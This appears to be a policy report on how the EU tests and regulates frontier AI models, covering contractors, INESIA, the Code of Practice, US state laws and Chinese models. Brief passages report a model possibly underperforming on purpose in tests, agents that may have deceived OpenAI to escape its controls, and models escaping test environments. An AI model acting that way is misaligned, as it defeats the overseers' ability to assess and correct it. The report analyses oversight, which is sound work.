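Hiring contractors was a sensible choice for a regulator that had to be ready by August 2026. The Commission recruits slowly, whereas FAR.AI and SecureBio already had people who knew how to test a model for dangerous biology. Contracting also took months, since the Office announced the tender in 2025 and the consortium learned it had won only in early 2026. But there might have been no one of the right nationality with the same experience to hire as an official.

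The private test sets are a second advantage. Suppose a model can answer half of a test's questions, but a fifth of the questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score rises from 50% to 60%, which would be enough to cross a 55% threshold. A leak would be more dangerous in a test of good behaviour, because a model that had seen the test in training could look safe without being safe. The Commission reduces this risk by keeping its tests private, though the contractors who write them also know the questions and have other clients.

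However, secrecy makes the results harder to use in diplomacy because other governments cannot check them. The Commission could ease this by publishing some questions after it stops using them, or by letting foreign scientists inspect a test confidentially. Either would also give model makers some idea of what to expect.

When FAR.AI's contract ends in early 2029, the Commission should still have the thresholds, software and questions, but it will find it harder to keep the skill of using them. Testers have to get a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation, and they learn from experience how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide and when a low score looks suspicious. AISI learned from its accident in July that it should watch its tests live. If a contractor had been running those tests for the AI Office, the Office would have learned this from a report.

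Tests become outdated quickly, as AISI's simulated network attack did, and a set of questions written in 2026 may be useless by 2029. The EU would then need people who can write harder questions, and if they all work for contractors, it would have to hire them again, possibly at a higher price.

The AI Office can limit the loss if its own staff take part in the testing. The joint workshops are a start, and FAR.AI says it will work closely with the Office. The Joint Research Centre, which is preparing the secure testing platform with ENISA, could also rerun the contractors' tests to check the scores. A small team of experienced, permanent testers would probably be more useful to the EU than another set of questions.

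The contractors' nationality is also a problem for a mediator. SecureBio mentions in its own announcement that it had already won a contract for similar evaluations from CAISI. Its tests may be as good as any, and using one supplier on both sides of the Atlantic makes the results easier to compare. But Beijing would notice that American organisations lead Europe's tests for biological weapons and that one of them also works for the US government. Fey and Ramsay argued that a mediator needs information of its own, and China could reasonably doubt that these results qualify.

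Washington might see the same fact as an advantage, since its own centre trusted SecureBio enough to hire it. It might also see it as a means of control. The June order cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and a similar order could bar American organisations from testing certain models for a foreign regulator. Nobody has proposed this, but the Commission has few ways to guard against it while so much of its expertise is American.

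### The Scientific Panel

The EU also draws on the expertise of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts set up under Implementing Regulation 2025/454. The panel was meant to start in August 2025 but was already facing a delay then, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission appointed its members in 2026.

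The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher at the University of Cambridge who has written about cooperation between Western and Chinese specialists on AI governance. According to Uuk, the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, one of the think tanks behind November's open letter. A company that received a critical alert might complain that Moës had already taken sides on enforcement, but excluding people with strong views on AI risk from the panel would rule out many of those who know most about it.

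Christoph points out that the AI Office can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. Their independence from the Commission would make their findings more believable abroad than those of the officials who enforce the Act. But the panel has no testing laboratory, and its knowledge of a particular model comes from public research and from what the Commission obtains. Like the contractors, panel members supplement the AI Office's own testers but do not replace them.

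The panel is more useful for disputes about evidence. If American and Chinese officials disagreed about what a test showed, the panel's sixty specialists from many countries could examine the method and report where they agreed with one another. This is close to the role Haas gave networks of experts, although it depends on both governments accepting a panel that the European Commission appointed.

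### France's institute and the other national bodies

Member states have limited power over frontier models. Their market surveillance authorities check AI systems after sale and can request documents, test systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). An authority in Madrid could examine a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model, but only the AI Office could take enforcement action over the model itself.

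In November 2026, sixteen member states had not finished setting up even these authorities, which were due by August 2025, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen one, and the other ten had made only a preliminary decision. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against them. The delay matters little for frontier models, but it suggests that many governments do not treat AI oversight as urgent.

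France is the main exception. Early in 2025 it created INESIA, which joins the work of these four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a team of government data scientists that helps regulators to examine digital platforms

The secretariat for defence and national security and the economics ministry's department for business steer INESIA on the prime minister's behalf. The institute's tasks are to study systemic risks that affect national security, support the application of AI rules, and evaluate how well and how reliably models perform.

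These four bodies cover much of what a testing institute needs. ANSSI understands attacks on computer networks, Inria does the underlying research, LNE knows how to make measurements that others can repeat, and PEReN can write the software. None of the four brings specialist knowledge of biological weapons, so INESIA would need help with that from other parts of the French state.

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts or employ people in its own name. Its testers therefore work for ANSSI, Inria, LNE or PEReN. If Anthropic wanted to give France a model before release, one of these bodies or the French state would have to sign the agreement. The arrangement was quick and cheap to set up and avoided moving specialists out of laboratories where they already worked well. But a company in San Francisco may find AISI easier to deal with, because AISI is one team with one director.

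Other member states do less of this kind of work. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has technical staff who follow how frontier models affect computer security, but it could not test Mythos. Spain created a separate agency for AI supervision, AESIA, before most other member states had chosen an authority. Its experience will mostly concern uses of AI in areas such as hiring or public services. That experience helps to enforce the Act but is of little use for judging whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack.

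### Two European seats in the International Network

The AI Office and the French testers meet their foreign counterparts in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included the EU, France, Britain, the United States and Japan, but not China.

In a joint exercise, several member institutes run the same test on the same model and compare their results. In 2025 they did this with AI agents. Singapore led the tests for data leaks and fraud, and Britain led those for cyberattacks. When two institutes get different scores from the same model, the cause is usually a difference in procedure, such as the number of attempts or the translation of the instructions. Institutes have to find these differences before any agreement that depends on a score.

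In the network, the AI Office represents the Commission and French officials represent France. The other 26 member states take part only through the Commission. The AI Office can draw on its legal powers and the information providers must give it. France can speak for a government with its own intelligence services and armed forces. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a question about whether a model could attack military networks would fall partly outside the Commission's competence.

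Having two seats may help Europe inside the network, where members share methods and more testers produce more results. But it would weaken Europe's position in talks with Washington and Beijing if the AI Office and INESIA reached different conclusions about a model. Under the AI Act, only the AI Office's conclusion could lead to measures against the company, but another government could quote whichever conclusion suited it better. The simplest remedy would be for the two bodies to run important tests together and publish one result.

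Christoph sees another use for the network. Other regulators can build on the AI Office's enforcement if it produces useful information about models in a form they can use. The Commission must protect business secrets, which limits what it can pass on about a particular model, but it could share test methods and report templates without naming anyone.

The network helps Europe less with China. China was not part of the group that set up the joint exercises, so a result the members accept would still be foreign to it. Chinese scientists would need a chance to run the same tests before both sides could accept the result.

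### Proposals for a single European team

In a letter published by Politico on 12 November 2026, the day before EU leaders met in Dublin to discuss AI, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needed an independent capacity to assess the most advanced models and the dangers they pose, according to ot.gr. They also asked for EU arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents and for investment in European frontier models, which they called a foundation for Europe's influence over the technology.

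Hungary had gone further in October, when it circulated an informal discussion paper. Its proposals included a network of national contact points for cases in which a company loses control of a model, and a pool of independent evaluators whom the authorities would vet and clear in advance. Hungary also wanted the law to require the presence of such evaluators in frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

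The most ambitious part is a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports that its members could join a company's work while it was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, compared this with Amodei's call for outside experts inside AI companies. He argued on 1 December that the companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take the matter over.

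Such a team would fill the largest gap in the EU's present powers, but the EU would probably have to amend the AI Act first, because the Act exempts research and testing before release. Enforcement would also be difficult, since most of the laboratories are in the United States and the EU's main means of pressure is access to its market. A company could avoid the inspectors by not selling the model in Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The threat of losing the European market would work better for models that a company wanted to sell widely, which eventually include a large share of the most capable ones.

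The power to stop a model might also make the team less welcome as a neutral tester. An American company would be giving foreign officials a veto over its most valuable product, and the American government has already rejected much milder rules. If the team could only test and report, companies and governments would have less to fear from it. AISI cannot punish companies, which may be one reason they show it so much.

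Hungary's idea of clearing evaluators in advance is more promising for an international agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states see the list of inspectors beforehand and can refuse individual names. A list of AI testers could work the same way, letting Washington and Beijing each object before an inspection became urgent. The EU would depend on its member states for the clearances, because national authorities vet people for access to classified information.

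The Finnish and Estonian request would be easier to meet, because it requires money and posts more than new law. The EU could enlarge the AI Office's safety unit, give ENISA a permanent team for frontier models, or set up a separate institute like Britain's. A separate institute could offer better pay and keep testers apart from the officials who impose fines, but it would take the longest to set up. Enlarging the safety unit would be quickest, though the Office's record suggests that the new posts would be harder to fill than to approve.

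According to Uuk, Virkkunen has asked for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, under which testers would stay in those organisations. This would suit France, which would keep INESIA, but it would do little for most other member states, which have no such organisation.

The leaders in Dublin did not settle the question. They agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Hungary, which wants EU experts to be able to halt a dangerous model, was still one of the six countries without a national authority to enforce the existing Act.

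## Has the EU's code of practice become a model for rules elsewhere?

The EU has no institute like AISI, but it has a detailed public text on what a frontier developer should do before and after releasing a model. The Commission published this text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods.

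If other governments copied the safety chapter, Europe could shape the rules for frontier AI without testing any models. It would also have a claim to be consulted on the wording of an American–Chinese agreement. But copying is hard to prove, because lawmakers and researchers in several countries drew on the same American company policies at the same time.

### One model's path through the safety chapter

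The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* contains ten commitments. Under the central ones, a company identifies the risks of each new model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company makes the model safer and repeats the process.

Suppose a company plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March 2027. It must finish a safety framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risk, at least two weeks before the release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

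The framework divides each main risk into measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. For hacking, Heron's makers might choose three tiers:

1. The model solves short exercises.
2. It takes over a small simulated network in at least half of its attempts.
3. It does the same to a well-defended network.

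The company then identifies Heron's risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first four lots in the AI Office's tender cover the same risks. The company must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include major accidents and harm to democracy and "non-human welfare".

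To analyse a risk, the company tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The tests must use state-of-the-art methods and give the model the kind of help a real attacker could provide.

Suppose Heron takes over the small network in three of ten attempts. That is below the second tier, but a model that really succeeds half the time would succeed three times or fewer in about one in six such tests. This is one reason the company must allow a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It could set a stricter limit or run more attempts. With 40 attempts, a model that succeeds half the time would succeed 12 times or fewer in less than one in a hundred tests.

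If Heron succeeds in 22 of the 40 attempts, it has reached the second tier. The company must then hold the model back unless it already has the safeguards its framework requires for that tier. The company could add filters or limit access to vetted users, and would then assess the risk again.

The company makes this decision itself, since the AI Office does not approve models before release. By the release date, the company must send the Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes the relevant test results, any available reports by outside evaluators and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. For Heron, the full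 report would then be due by 22 March, after three weeks of public use.

The company may also black out parts of the report if its own country's national security laws require it. The American government, which cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, could therefore limit what the AI Office reads about an American model.

After the release, the company must keep monitoring Heron and update the report at least every six months while it is among the company's most capable models, unless little has changed. It must also report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

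| What the model was involved in | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

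### Outside evaluators and security

Companies must test a model themselves and also let qualified independent evaluators test it. One of the two exceptions is for a company that searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

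The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would make it materially riskier. This saves a company from repeating expensive tests for a small update, but it relies on the company's own view of what has changed. There is no sign that OpenAI used the exception for GPT-6 Astra, but AISI's tests of that model showed that an outsider can find a difference the company's own tests missed.

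After release, companies must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. Companies may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The code lets evaluators apply for access under published criteria, whereas AISI negotiates similar access with each company.

The security rules are meant mainly to prevent model theft. At a minimum, a company must plan for insiders, which can include AI models, and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The minimum does not explicitly include foreign intelligence services, although a company must also plan for any other attackers it expects. In talks between Washington and Beijing, theft by a state would probably be the main worry.

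### Who wrote it and who signed it

Nine experts led the three working groups behind the chapter. Only two clearly worked in the EU at the time: Matthias Samwald at the Medical University of Vienna and Daniel Privitera at the KIRA Center in Berlin. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known of the nine, works in Montreal. Marietje Schaake and Anka Reuel were at Stanford, Marta Ziosi at Oxford and Nitarshan Rajkumar at Cambridge. Markus Anderljung was at GovAI, a British centre now subcontracted on the AI Office's weapons tests. Alexander Zacherl had worked at AISI.

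Most of the nine are EU citizens, so the list reflects where European experts go to work as much as a shortage of them. It also shows that the Commission can bring together experts it does not employ. Foreign governments might trust such a group more than a team of Commission officials, but its members can just as easily advise the British or US government.

The Commission's latest list, from September 2026, has 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Neither Meta nor any large Chinese developer has signed.

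The European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names in April. Eight smaller firms have since come off the list and one has joined. The Commission does not explain the change on its page, but it matters little for frontier risk because all the big developers stayed. The signatories belong to a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which gives its officials regular contact with the companies they supervise.

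### How the Code fared in 2026

The first big test of the Code came in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most worrying model of the spring. Anthropic had signed the Code, but it had not put the model on the EU market, so it did not have to submit a Model Report, the chapter's main reporting duty.

The July incidents tested the deadlines. The five-day period starts when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI reached that point in the Hugging Face incident, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. Commission officials did not say what day OpenAI informed them.

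Anthropic's case exposed a gap in the deadline, which starts only when a company finds out about an incident. Anthropic could have met it even though it disclosed break-ins dating back to April only at the end of July. The authors warned that records may be lost by the time a company notices an incident and asked for tracking systems to be in place beforehand, but they set no deadline for noticing.

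The chapter may weaken the companies' argument that testing is outside the Commission's authority. Signatories promised to assess risk and track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development before release. A voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope, but a company would find it awkward to argue in court that its signed promise did not cover those tests.

Outside evaluation has been uneven. The code's safety chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research had three days with Astra. That does not prove a breach, because the figure is only an example and AISI also tested Astra. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used American organisations and not AISI, which the chapter allows because evaluators don't have to be European or public. A European rule can therefore create more work for American evaluators without adding to European evaluators'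 expertise.

Another weakness is the "state of the art" standard, which a company can meet even if the best available method does not work. Companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to prevent a model from hiding its abilities in tests, but OpenAI's experiment with Astra suggested that the company could not reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose. That leaves only the safety margin as protection, and nobody knows how large it would have to be.

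### California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Commission published the Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, contains many of the same elements, including a safety framework, a report on each new model and a duty to report incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

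New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. She approved an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's law word for word.

| Duty | EU safety chapter | California | New York |
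|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Public | Public, and "in detail" |
| Release decision | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable against its stated criteria | Company describes how it reviews risks before release | Same as California |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Company describes how it uses third parties | Same as California |
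| Report on a new model | Detailed report to the AI Office | Public summary | Public summary |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The documented sources of the American laws are domestic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of a California working group, which the governor convened after vetoing an earlier bill in 2024. In the law's opening findings, the legislators mention the working group and the frameworks that major developers had already published voluntarily, but not the EU.

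According to JD Supra, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders used California's law as the framework for New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the later amendment as bringing New York's law even closer to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the two laws have the same scope, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's.

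Drafts of the EU Code were public while California was writing its own rules, so some Californian lawmakers may well have read them. A company that already has a framework for the EU would probably reuse much of it in California. But neither possibility is evidence that the lawmakers copied the Code.

Neither California nor New York adopted the Code's most distinctive element, compulsory outside evaluation. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, to reduce opposition to their bill. New York's final law also omits the audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would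 depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The American laws go further than the EU's in one respect. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Commission cannot usually demand information about a model that a company uses only internally. Californian officials may therefore learn about a company's unreleased models before the Commission does, although they must keep the summaries confidential.

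California's law requires large developers to describe how they have incorporated "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (Governor of California, 2025), and a company could cite the EU Code in that description. However, reporting to the AI Office would not satisfy California's incident rules, because only federal rules can substitute for them.

### The Shanghai framework

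The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, the same month the Commission published the Code. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* describes the framework as an example for developers to follow, so it is not binding.

Under the framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on its further development or release. In the EU chapter, by contrast, each company sets its own limits.

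The EU code and the Shanghai red lines sometimes use very similar wording. One of the Shanghai red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The EU code describes the weapons risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". But the phrase was already common among people who study AI and weapons, so the similarity doesn't show that either group had read the other's text.

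The available evidence of borrowing again points to the United States. In December 2024, seven months before the Code came out, *Towards AI-45° Law (2024)* presented the yellow line as a complement to existing safeguards such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The Shanghai laboratory's safety research builds on the idea in that paper, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2025)*. For biology, the framework relies on two tests that American researchers created, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

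The Shanghai researchers have also applied their limits to frontier models in seven areas of risk, so the framework is more than a statement of principles. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

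The newer Chinese *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written by Tse, Galeev and colleagues from Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, appeared in November and deals with the risks of open-weight models, which the Code covers only thinly. The EU chapter's security duties end when a company makes a model's parameters available for download, and they do not apply to a model weaker than one that is already available. That is reasonable, since nobody needs to steal a model they can download for free. But anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Europeans may have something to learn from the Chinese framework here.

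### Did the EU only write down American practice?

An American official could object that the Code contains little European knowledge because it mostly records what American companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, provides the best evidence for this. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies.

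The mapping supports a weaker claim than the objection. Five companies are fewer than half of those studied, and a relevant passage may describe an intention rather than a practice. Stelling and her colleagues also stressed that they were not judging legal compliance. Some measures had less support, and the draft Code changed before publication.

A 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute compares the chapter's measures on governance and reporting with the policies of eight developers, and shows where the Code went beyond them. OpenAI had no written duty to tell anyone outside the company if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. xAI's policy named no body to oversee risk management, did not mention audits, and reserved the right to decide that a model's benefits outweighed a bad test result. By signing the chapter, xAI agreed to assign that oversight and to release a model only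 if it judged the risks acceptable. The Code therefore probably adds more duties for companies with weak policies than for Anthropic or OpenAI.

The table is also a small example of influence, because an organisation outside government used the European text as the standard for assessing both American and Chinese companies. It found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

The Code borrows in places from company policies, but it can serve as the draft of an international agreement, and they probably cannot. Beijing is unlikely to accept Anthropic's policy as a draft, since Anthropic could rewrite it the following month. The Code is public, belongs to no company and defines its terms, and most of the large American developers have accepted its safety chapter. Drafting is one of the mediator's jobs that require technical knowledge, but it does not require secret access to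 a model.

The draft would still lack its most important numbers, because the Code lets each company set its own risk limits. If one company set its limit for hacking at success in 50% of attempts and another at 90%, a model that succeeded in 70% would exceed only the first company's limit. Washington and Beijing would need a single limit. The thresholds that the AI Office's contractors are preparing could help them set one, but no Chinese developer has agreed even to the Code's procedure. The Trump administration, which wants CAISI to guard against European regulation, might also reject wording because it came from Europe.

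The similarity between the Code and the Shanghai framework helps Europe less than it might seem. If American and Chinese specialists already discuss thresholds and early warnings in similar terms, they have less need for European drafters to supply the basic vocabulary.

Incident reporting may be a better opening, because the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and will have to decide what belongs in it. California's definition would be a poor basis because it mostly requires death, injury or damage on a very large scale. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count only if officials decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. Under the EU chapter, a serious cyberattack is enough. Two rival governments would need to change the European list of harms and deadlines before using it, above all to protect what each wants to keep secret,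 but the list already exists and is more detailed than the American state laws.

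## Can EU law give Europe a view into Chinese frontier models?

No large Chinese developer has signed the Code, which is voluntary, but the AI Act binds anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, including a company in Beijing. In principle, the Commission can therefore require Chinese and American developers to answer the same questions, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do.

### When a Chinese company falls under the Act

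A company becomes subject to the Act when it first supplies a model in the EU in the course of business. The examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include selling access over the internet, launching a chatbot or phone app, and uploading a model to a public site for download.

The upload example matters most because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. A Chinese developer could fall under the Act without an office or a paying customer in Europe. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

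A developer can exclude the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the provider. The Commission could question that company, but it probably wouldn't know how the developer trained the model.

*Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models* requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before entering the market. It also requires the representative to end the arrangement and tell the AI Office if they have reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. A European law firm could therefore be the first to warn the Commission about a Chinese client.

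Developers of free and open-source models do not need a representative and do not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office. The lawmakers reasoned that a model is already fairly transparent if anyone can download and study it. This exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties that then apply, such as making the model safe and secure, also cover open-source models. Publishing the parameters lets outsiders test a model, but it does not reveal what the developer found in its own tests, and it makes misuse harder to stop.

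The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. It may contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, but not by citing its safeguards, and it has to comply in the meantime.

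### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its parameters. Some steps in the legal argument about K3 are much firmer than others.

| Step | How firm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K3 is a general-purpose model | Practically certain | It writes text and code and handles many kinds of task |
| Moonshot has placed it on the EU market | Very likely | Anyone can download it, unless Moonshot has clearly excluded the EU |
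| Moonshot needs an EU representative | Very likely | K3's licence is too restrictive for the open-source exemption |
| K3 has systemic risk | Disputed | Its computing total and its rank among advanced models are both open to argument |

The third step depends on the licence. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. K3 is therefore open-weight but not open-source under the Act, so Moonshot needs a representative whether or not the model has systemic risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the representative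 has to show its mandate only to the AI Office, on request, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Moonshot has appointed one.

The fourth step is harder, partly because of how the Commission counts computing. Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. If he is right, Moonshot would have to count the computing that produced those answers, unless they were publicly available, but not the computing used to train Fable. K3 could then be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

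Outsiders cannot settle the matter by estimating training compute themselves. When a company publishes no details, the research group Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. That method would overestimate the compute behind a model that became capable with unusually little of it, which is the case in dispute. The guidelines also allow a company's own estimate to be off by 30%, so even an honest report of 8 × 10²⁴ operations could mean a true figure just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

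The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less computing power, and that the EU should supplement the threshold with measures of capability.

Moonshot's best defence against designation would come from Western testers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 scored 32% on a test of writing attacks on software flaws, while the strongest American models averaged 76%. Moonshot could argue that K3 therefore does not meet the Act's definition, which requires a model to "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The Commission could reply that the test covers only hacking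 and that K3 does much better on general benchmarks. It could also cite K3's reach among businesses, which the Act treats as a separate ground for designation.

### The requests to Chinese companies

According to the German news agency dpa, Virkkunen said on 9 October 2026 that several Chinese companies, which she did not name, had received binding requests for information, as OpenAI and Anthropic had. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports her as saying that the safety questions went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20. These add up to roughly the "more than 30" companies the Commission had mentioned earlier, so Mondaq was probably wrong to apply that figure to the copyright questions alone.

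Neither report specifies which questions the Chinese companies received. A summary of training data would help publishers, but Europe would learn something about frontier risk from an answer about whether agents can escape a test environment. Since the safety group was limited to the most advanced models, it probably included at least one Chinese developer.

If a Chinese developer received the safety questions, it replied, since Virkkunen said in November that every recipient had. This would be the first sign that the Act can be used to get safety information from a Chinese laboratory, though the reply may be evasive, and the Commission has not published any replies. The follow-up questions of 6 November went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

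The AI Office has less routine contact with Chinese developers than with American ones, because the taskforce in which it meets companies is for signatories of the Code. Non-signatories must instead explain to the Office how they comply, and the Commission warned in its guidelines that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Z.ai or DeepSeek could therefore face more formal scrutiny than OpenAI and have a much less comfortable relationship with the officials involved.

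### Testing Chinese models without permission

Western institutes have learned a good deal about Chinese models without any legal powers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. It checked its setup by reproducing some of the scores Z.ai had published.

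CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking and mathematics, and chose the benchmarks before seeing any results. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind American models, whereas DeepSeek's own selection of tests had put V4 level with American models about two months older. V4 did nearly as well as the best American model in mathematics but much worse on two tests whose questions were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

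CAISI combined the scores with a method that exam boards use to compare pupils. Each model gets an ability rating and each task a difficulty rating, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of success. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260 and V4 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 should succeed about 39% of the time.

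The British institute concentrated on hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on ten runs of "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack. It then looked for the American model with the most similar results and compared release dates.

| Model | Tester | What it tested | Lag behind closed models |
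|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
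| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

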